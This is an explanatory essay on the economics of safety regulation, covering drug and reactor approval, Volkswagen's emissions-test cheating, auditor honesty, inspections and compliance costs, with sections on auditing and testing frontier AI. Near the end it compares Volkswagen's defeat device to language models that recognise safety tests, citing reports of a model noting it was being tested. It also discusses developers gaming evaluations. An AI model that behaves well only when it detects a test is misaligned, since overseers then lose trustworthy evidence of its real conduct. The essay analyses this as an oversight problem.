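Sam Peltzman, who claimed that bolder driving had cancelled out the benefits of car safety standards, made a similar case against the 1962 drug law. In a 1973 study, he found that companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He reasoned that if the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, doctors should have valued the remaining new ones more highly than before, but he found little sign of this in sales and prices. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

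The FDA and its defenders replied that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of new drugs fell more sharply in the United States than elsewhere. Development also took longer. By 1976 developing a new drug cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute.

Peltzman's argument is weaker where it uses sales to judge whether drugs work. Patients often recover on their own, so they and their doctors may go on paying for a useless drug. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman was probably right that the law kept out or delayed many good drugs, but he underestimated how many ineffective ones people had been buying.

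Beta blockers show that requiring approval before sale can both delay useful drugs and keep out harmful ones. British doctors prescribed propranolol for chest pain from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for that use until 1973. Some Americans probably died for lack of it. Practolol, another beta blocker sold in Britain, turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Americans escaped that harm because the FDA had never approved it.

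Delay is most expensive in an emergency. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) estimates that a half-year delay in approving Covid-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the FDA moved unusually quickly. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to untested remedies that the FDA doesn't control. The estimate is a good argument for faster procedures in a pandemic, but it does not show that governments should have skipped the trials. Without trials, nobody would have known which vaccines worked, and fewer people might have agreed to take one.

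Some delay comes from a shortage of reviewers, not the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff. Typical approval times for new drugs then fell from about two years to about one, even though companies still had to prove their drugs were safe and effective.

### Faster licences for reactors

Reactor licensing has been even slower. NuScale, an American company, spent about $500 million preparing its application to certify a small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC completed the certification in January 2023. Such delays can harm health too, because the power a reactor would have supplied may come from burning coal or gas.

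In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to speed up. President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to meet fixed deadlines, including 18 months for deciding on a licence to build and operate a reactor (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). If a review runs past its deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees the NRC can recover, according to POWER Magazine.

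Several of the resulting changes save time without obviously weakening safety. In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. Earlier rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions. Under Part 53 they must instead present "a defensible safety case" and keep their risk analysis up to date for the life of the plant, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A 2023 analysis of an earlier draft estimated savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million per applicant, as reported in *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* by the investor Nucleation Capital. In October the NRC also agreed to accept test data from government demonstration reactors, though applicants must still show that their own plant complies.

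The NRC has also shortened its hearings, which often took years, partly because they started only after its engineers had finished their review. Under a rule finalised on 30 October 2026, hearings will run at the same time as the review, and most should take about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

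In a riskier change, the NRC announced in November that the independent safety committee would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other issues important to safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The committee's chairman supports this, and experts' time is scarce. But somebody has to decide what counts as novel before the experts look at it. Boeing avoided scrutiny of MCAS by describing it as part of an existing system, and a reactor company under time pressure would be tempted to do the same. The fee cap adds to the danger by giving the NRC a financial reason to finish on time even when its engineers still have questions.

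Faster licensing may also help nuclear power less than its supporters hope. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were licensed in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Most of the delay came from problems during construction, including unfinished designs, faulty components and the main contractor's bankruptcy.

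### When is approval worth the delay?

Prior approval is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits people lose by waiting. Suppose a new drug has a 95% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 5% chance of killing 50,000 people before anyone traces the deaths to it. Delaying the drug for a two-year trial would result in an expected 1,900 deaths that the drug could have prevented. If the trial has a 90% chance of detecting a deadly drug, it would prevent an expected 2,250 deaths, so regulators should require the trial.

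The answer changes if the harm is smaller, easier to stop or harder to detect in a trial. If a bad drug would kill 10,000 people instead of 50,000, the trial would save 450 expected lives. If doctors would notice the problem and stop prescribing after 5,000 deaths, the trial would save 225. If the trial had only a 30% chance of exposing the danger, it would save 750. In each case, the delay would cause more deaths than the trial would prevent.

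This helps explain why Americans need permission to sell a drug but not a new model of car. A defective car usually kills a few people at a time, and a recall can fix the other cars of that model. A new airliner puts hundreds of people at risk on every flight, tests can reveal most of its faults, and passengers can keep flying on older models in the meantime. The case for requiring approval in advance is strong for airliners, provided that someone independent examines the maker's assumptions.

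Reactors are harder to judge. An accident can make land uninhabitable for decades, and under the Price-Anderson liability cap, operators would not pay for the worst of the damage. But nobody can test a meltdown the way a company tests a drug, so the regulator has to rely on calculations. Extra years of review are useful only if they uncover something the calculations left out, such as a flood that disables every generator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes proposals to make AI developers prove that their risks stay below a set threshold. These proposals face the same difficulty, because a regulator would need tests that a dangerous model could not pass.

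## How are standards written and enforced so that compliance is real?

A limit on risk is only useful if the regulator can tell whether a firm has met it. Hazards range from easy to almost impossible to measure, which affects what form of standard a regulator should choose and how firms can cheat.

### What the regulator has to know

A design standard requires a specific device or method, so the regulator must know which one works, and it must suit nearly every firm. That is realistic when firms use similar equipment that changes slowly, as petrol stations do. Where firms differ, the required device will be wasteful at some sites and inadequate at others. Firms also have little reason to look for anything better.

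A regulator can write a performance standard without knowing how firms should meet it, but it must be able to measure the result. The measurement can be indirect, as when an inspector calculates a power plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Other results, such as a chemical plant's safety, are much harder to measure, because even an unsafe plant can run for ten years without an explosion.

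Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based standards are most useful when firms are too varied for a single required design and harm is too hard to measure. Firms know their own plants better than the regulator does. The table summarises their argument.

| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms vary or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is easy to measure** | Design or performance standard | Performance standard |
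| **Harm is hard to measure** | Design standard | Management-based standard |

Meat processing shows why a regulator might set rules for how companies manage hazards. American inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover only a few samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required processors to identify every step where they could control a hazard, set a limit for that step, and record whether they kept to it. A ham producer might set a minimum cooking temperature, check each batch, and hold back any that fell short. The department also kept performance limits for salmonella and E. coli.

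Rules meant to give firms flexibility are hard to word. A Massachusetts rule on toxic chemicals asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less, which gives an inspector little to check. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from the first start-up to equipment inspections. Inspectors can check this list more easily, but each added detail leaves firms less flexibility.

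The regulator also needs staff who can recognise a bad plan. In 2002 Congress's auditors reported that meat inspectors typically did not know enough microbiology to evaluate the plans they were reading.

### Plans that exist only on paper

Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not require them to carry out the plan. The state expects firms to find that some of the changes save money. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. But a firm can legally ignore a problem that is expensive to fix.

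Forcing firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from looking for improvements. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that would earn the firm $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to the firm. If the study also has a 10% chance of finding a change that helps only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on that change, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not doing it. In most cases, therefore, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through, and it needs to see the data behind the plan.

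California's AI law creates a similar temptation for large developers to keep their frameworks vague, because the state could later accuse them of breaking any precise promise they make.

Planning rules seem to have reduced pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 American factories after 14 states adopted such rules in the 1990s. Factories under the rules cut their toxic releases more than others did and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals.

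These figures come from the factories' own reports, and a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a factory that uses 10,100 pounds releases 3,000 of them into the air. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it can stop reporting, and its recorded releases fall to zero even though its actual releases have barely changed. According to EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research the agency funded, this effect may explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. It is less of a problem for Bennear's comparison, because factories in every state reported to the same federal inventory. It would bias her comparison only if the planning rules made factories more likely to drop below the threshold.

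*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

Coglianese and Nash found less encouraging results elsewhere. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary EPA programme in 1998 and showed large improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme began. A campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston improved the water, but the researchers who studied it gave much of the credit to inspections and enforcement. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies can help but are too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment. They warn that without strong incentives, a firm may set up a management system that changes very little.

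### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

A performance standard avoids the problem of empty plans, but a firm may meet it only while someone is measuring. Volkswagen did this with the exhaust of its diesel cars for six years.

American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's drive wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. During the test, the wheels turned but the steering wheel barely moved. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the pattern matched a test, the software switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had not managed to design a diesel engine that would both meet the American limit and appeal to buyers.

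Regulators learned of this from outside researchers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel exhaust on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their 2014 report showed one Volkswagen emitting up to 35 times the limit and another up to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found they still failed.

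Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and California refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. Unlike the safety standards, the American emission limits require government approval before sale, so the regulators could block sales until they got an explanation, without having to prove fraud first.

About 11 million cars worldwide, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States, had Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The scandal cost it more than €30 billion in total, including buybacks, repairs and compensation. The European Union now tests new models on the road as well as in the laboratory.

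Regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. In 1998 seven makers of lorry engines settled allegations by the US government that their software weakened emission controls during motorway driving. Together they paid about $83 million in civil penalties, which may have been too little to deter a company the size of Volkswagen.

### When does a fine deter?

As in the race between two developers, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) has to exceed what a firm gains by breaking the rule. If an AI developer with annual turnover of $40 billion can gain $200 million by skipping a safeguard, and regulators have a 50% chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $400 million, or 1% of turnover.

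| Penalty if caught | Total | Expected penalty | Net result of skipping the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine of $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | Gain of $199.5 million |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | $90 million | Gain of $110 million |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $600 million | Loss of $400 million |

Only the last penalty in the table deters the developer, because at a 50% chance of detection the fine has to exceed $400 million. The single fine equals California's maximum for one violation by a large AI developer, and the 3% fine matches the European Union's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models.

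Even the 3% fine, the largest in the table, deters this developer only if the chance of detection is better than one in six. If regulators have only a 10% chance of finding out, the expected penalty falls to $120 million and skipping the safeguard becomes profitable again.

Fines also work better alongside an order to fix the problem. If regulators catch the developer and make it install the safeguard, it loses the $200 million it had gained. Any fine above $200 million is then enough, and $1 million a day for 180 days comes close, at $180 million.

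Higher fines are an unreliable substitute for inspectors, though governments may be tempted by them because they cost nothing to enact. A firm with too few assets can't pay a large fine, and officials hesitate to ruin a major employer. Managers may also have moved on before the company pays. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, a penalty the company could not take on for them.

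### Auditors who depend on their clients

Many governments leave compliance checks to private auditors, and the audited firm usually chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports violations may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Boeing employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits. The rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly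 $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which each factory had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

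Near the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-system audit readings falsely showed compliance.

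The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report.

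Some cheating continued. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. Factories also knew their audit dates in advance and could clean up for the day. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a better-paid auditor could still sell a favourable report.

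### Inspections by lottery

Government inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for their pay, but critics say that inspections eliminate jobs without making workplaces safer. The critics' claim is hard to test because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened. Injuries may then fall only because the previous year was unusually bad.

California's workplace-safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allows a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar eligible workplaces that were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress. The researchers found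 no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings, though a study of this size could miss a small one.

A larger federal study at first gave a weaker result. OSHA had used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect, and the same three researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, reports that an inspection reduced injuries causing days off work by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. This was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The final version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

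The lower figure is probably too low, because it covers a shorter period and doesn't adjust for the 24% of workplaces not chosen for inspection that OSHA inspected within the next three years anyway. At about $3,400 per inspection, it still implies that OSHA spent only about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented. Neither study measures how much the mere possibility of an inspection makes firms more careful, because the uninspected workplaces faced that possibility too.

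Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Sending inspectors to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. But if a regulator followed such a formula strictly, the remaining firms could work out that they wouldn't be inspected, so the regulator should keep some visits random.

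### Who should audit AI developers, and what should they see?

Researchers can't run a similar trial on AI catastrophes because there are too few frontier developers and the events are too rare to count. Anyone designing AI audits therefore has to rely on experience from other fields. Their design already matters in practice because Illinois has passed a law requiring audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception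 by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a developer as determined as Volkswagen might still deceive its auditors.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training, the company's decisions about computing power and its internal records. Some of this information is commercially valuable or would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to selected auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. They want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can also cause harm. An audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, which for an AI system could be within days. Companies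 would therefore need automatic monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident, in addition to periodic reviews.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies' accounts.

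The Gujarat experiment suggests giving priority to how auditors are paid and to repeat checks, because auditors there already faced compulsory rotation and the threat of losing their licences and still filed false reports. For AI, a public body could pay auditors from a levy on developers, assign them to companies and have a second team repeat some of the tests without warning. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations have the necessary expertise, and some may have other business with the developers. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. Their arguments may still be right, but this potential gain is a reason for someone else to set the auditors' terms.

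### Can a test certify that a model is safe enough?

An auditor also needs a standard to test against. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) observes that the main AI laws and frameworks require developers to manage risk without setting an acceptable failure rate. It proposes that a public authority first set a maximum failure rate for a stated use. Testers would then estimate the system's true rate from its responses, without needing access to its internal workings.

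Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses normally takes about three million tests without a failure, a difficulty that drug trials also face with rare side effects. Levy and Perl recommend a method called RoMA, which needs far fewer tests. A tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and an error occurs at 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve a score reaches it about once in 3.5 million cases. The tester repeats this for many pictures and averages the results.

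The method's estimates were within 1% of the exact failure rate on small networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate that rate. But the estimate for rare failures may be badly wrong when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this can happen when a tester adds random typing errors to the text given to a language model. The method also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, so it is better suited to an automatic braking system than to a chatbot that a criminal is trying to trick into helping with a weapon. Publicly setting an acceptable failure rate would still be useful, because it would stop each developer from choosing its own.

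Developers may also learn to do well on a test without becoming safer, and keeping the questions secret may not be enough to prevent this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers. Published tests score the developers on abilities such as coding, communication and safety. The developers infer from their scores which abilities each test rewards and invest accordingly. If a test gives coding more weight than customers do, scores can rise faster than customers' satisfaction. Making the tests private narrowed this gap for most tests but widened it for a few, because the private versions rewarded a different mix of abilities. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since its assumptions partly build the gap into the model. The simulation also measures customers' satisfaction,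 which is a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

A secret test can still fail if the model detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to detect safety tests in training without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. The engineers in West Virginia avoided this problem by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. For AI, the closest equivalent is to monitor models in real use and investigate incidents, but this reveals a dangerous model only after people have started using it.

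## What do binding rules cost, and who gains from them?

Audits, tests and safety plans cost money, and a firm that can easily afford them may gain if its rivals can't. Critics of regulation therefore often doubt the motives behind a safety rule as well as its benefits. They also argue that rules keep out new firms and delay inventions that would have made people safer.

### Rules that industries ask for

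In his classic article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Scholars now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler didn't use the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

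Stigler argued that an industry with political power would want rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a rule can keep them out. By his figures, American limits on oil imports cost the public at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since Congress created the board in 1938.

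Stigler's most detailed example is the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, at which lorries competed less well. The link with road quality fits an ordinary public purpose, since heavy lorries damage weak roads, so even Stigler's evidence shows several interests influencing one rule.

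Stigler's theory is less convincing for safety standards than for controls on prices and entry, which supplied most of his examples. Carmakers fought the airbag rule for years and called the 1970 exhaust limits impossible. Stigler allowed for burdensome rules but thought them exceptional. He also found that politics tends to favour an industry's small firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. An industry can therefore shape a rule to its advantage without its biggest companies gaining the most.

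### Butter, whiskey and canned beef

The first broad federal law on food and medicines, passed in 1906, had support both from companies trying to hurt their rivals and from people worried about what they were eating. Law and Libecap (2006) describe the companies' side in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*. Dairy farmers had already obtained a federal tax of two cents a pound on margarine and an annual fee of $600 for each maker in 1886. Producers of straight whiskey wanted the labels on cheaper blended whiskey to reveal its contents. Two groups of baking-powder makers each called the other's product dangerous and tried to get a law against it.

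Consumers also had good reason to want regulation. Government chemists found watered milk, butter mixed with margarine, and lard mixed with cottonseed oil. One congressman explained in 1885 that a buyer who missed a shoe's paper sole in the shop would discover it by wearing the shoe, but that detecting adulterated food took a laboratory. Women's organisations campaigned for honest labels.

For years the companies' conflicting demands blocked every bill. In 1905 and 1906, magazine articles about fraudulent medicines and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, set in Chicago's meat plants, made it politically risky to oppose a law. Law and Libecap conclude that producers, consumers and ambitious officials all shaped the act, but none gained as much as they had expected because they could not fully control the agency or the courts that applied it.

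Meat inspection followed a similar course. Newman (2024) argues in *Playing the Defense* that the large Chicago meatpackers turned a hostile bill to their advantage. The Senate's version of the 1906 Meat Inspection Act would have made packers pay for inspections. Their representative told Congress that the packers did not mind more inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms without inspectors never lost money on condemned animals. The final act made taxpayers pay for inspection and made it compulsory for all meat sold across state lines.

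Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, calls this cronyism. The packers gained by shifting the cost to taxpayers. But extending inspection to small firms also protected those firms' customers, and Newman himself reports that the big packers had secretly sold condemned meat in the 1890s. He notes that the number of meat firms fell from 1,367 to 1,080 in the decade after 1889, during which Congress passed an earlier inspection law. That decline doesn't establish the law's effect, because large plants were also cheaper to run.

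Sam Peltzman, the critic of car and drug regulation, has a milder theory than Stigler's. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still weaken competition. Large drug companies, for example, can afford the required trials far more easily than small ones.

### Why the same rule costs a small firm more

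Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, meaning it hardly depends on how much the firm sells. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on audits and documents. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for developers whose revenue is below $500 million.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
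|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The exemption probably keeps the smallest developer from having to close or sell itself to a larger one, but it leaves the heaviest burden on firms just above the limit.

American companies show much the same pattern. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* uses data on employees' occupations to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill goes on complying with regulations. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* summarises an earlier version of the study, which attributed 97% of the gap between small and medium-sized firms to differences in what the law required of them. Beyond medium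 size, the share falls as firms spread the fixed costs over more business. These figures cover regulations of every kind and do not measure their benefits.

A size threshold also gives firms a reason to stay small. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and meet other labour requirements. Suppose these duties would cost a firm with 49 employees €100,000 a year. The firm would then lose money by launching a product that would earn it €60,000 a year but require two more workers, while a firm with 30 employees would profit from the same product.

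Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found this effect in French data. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovated more when demand grew in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Using an economic model fitted to these patterns, Aghion and his colleagues estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

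The law discouraged only minor improvements. Firms with a major invention went ahead, presumably because it would take them well past the threshold and easily cover the extra cost. The 5.7% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and because it concerns labour law, it is not an estimate of what a safety standard would cost.

California's AI law has a similar threshold at $500 million in revenue, but few developers are likely to turn down growth to stay under it, because a frontier developer hopes to multiply its revenue, as a French firm with a major invention does. The law's other threshold, based on computing power, can go out of date like any fixed technical limit. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, predicts that an ability that needs enormous computing power today will need much less in 18 months. It recommends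 regulating the company instead of the model.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, and firms that break it can be fined up to 4% of their revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. It is not a safety standard, but economists have studied its effect on new products and young companies unusually closely.

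In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so the missing apps probably included some that millions of people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about 32% of the value they get from apps.

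A response from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's cleanup of its app store may explain the loss of apps attributed to the privacy law. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it carried out its first large-scale cleanup in 2018. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, well before the law took effect. Apple had regularly removed old apps, and its store saw no similar drop even though it was subject to the same law. If the law had eliminated a third of all apps, Apple's store should have shrunk sharply too.

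The criticism makes the one-third figure hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These figures are self-reported, and the survey missed developers who had left the business.

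Investment in young EU companies also fell relative to investment elsewhere. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly venture deals in the EU dropped by 26.1% relative to the United States in the GDPR's first year. For companies up to three years old, the relative drop was 30.3%. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

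As with the factory jobs that counties lost under the Clean Air Act, a relative drop can exaggerate the loss, because a deal that moves from Europe to America lowers the European figure and raises the American one. The researchers acknowledged that some of the missing investment may have gone to American firms, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Europe would still have lost that investment.

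Later work suggests that American investors in particular held back. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

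The law also seems to have helped the largest technology companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. A working paper by Johnson and Shriver estimated that market concentration rose 17% as a result, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites, also found that Google gained while most suppliers lost.

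Some of this was the law's purpose, since using fewer suppliers means sharing personal data with fewer companies. Janßen and colleagues note that the drop in use of outside suppliers was temporary. But the finding about concentration is stronger than the one about apps, because two separate datasets support it. That finding also supports the critics' claim that large firms can gain from a rule, whether or not they asked for it.

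### When a clear rule encourages business

Rules can also bring firms into a market by protecting them from unpredictable lawsuits. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) assume that courts make mistakes and that some businesses bring the public more benefit than their owners can collect.

Suppose a company has a reactor design that is already safe enough, so extra precautions would achieve nothing. Building it would earn the company $3 million and benefit society by $20 million in total. There is a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, so the expected harm is $10 million and society's expected net gain is $10 million. Under a negligence rule, the company should owe nothing after an accident, because it took reasonable care. But if courts wrongly blame such companies half the time, it faces expected damages of $5 million. It could avoid this liability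 by spending $4 million on the useless precautions. Either cost exceeds the $3 million it would earn, so it doesn't build the reactor.

If a regulator examines the design beforehand and declares it safe, and courts respect that decision, the company builds the plant. This holds even if the regulator makes some mistakes, as long as it mostly protects the designs that deserve protection.

The legal protection a firm should get for following the rule depends on its product. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that full immunity from lawsuits makes sense only if even a careless firm's product does more good than harm. They think this may be true of some very valuable medicines, but not of cars or aircraft. For other products, following the rule should reduce the damages a firm pays but not eliminate them. These results come from a theoretical model, so they show that a clear standard could attract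 firms but don't establish that any particular standard has done so.

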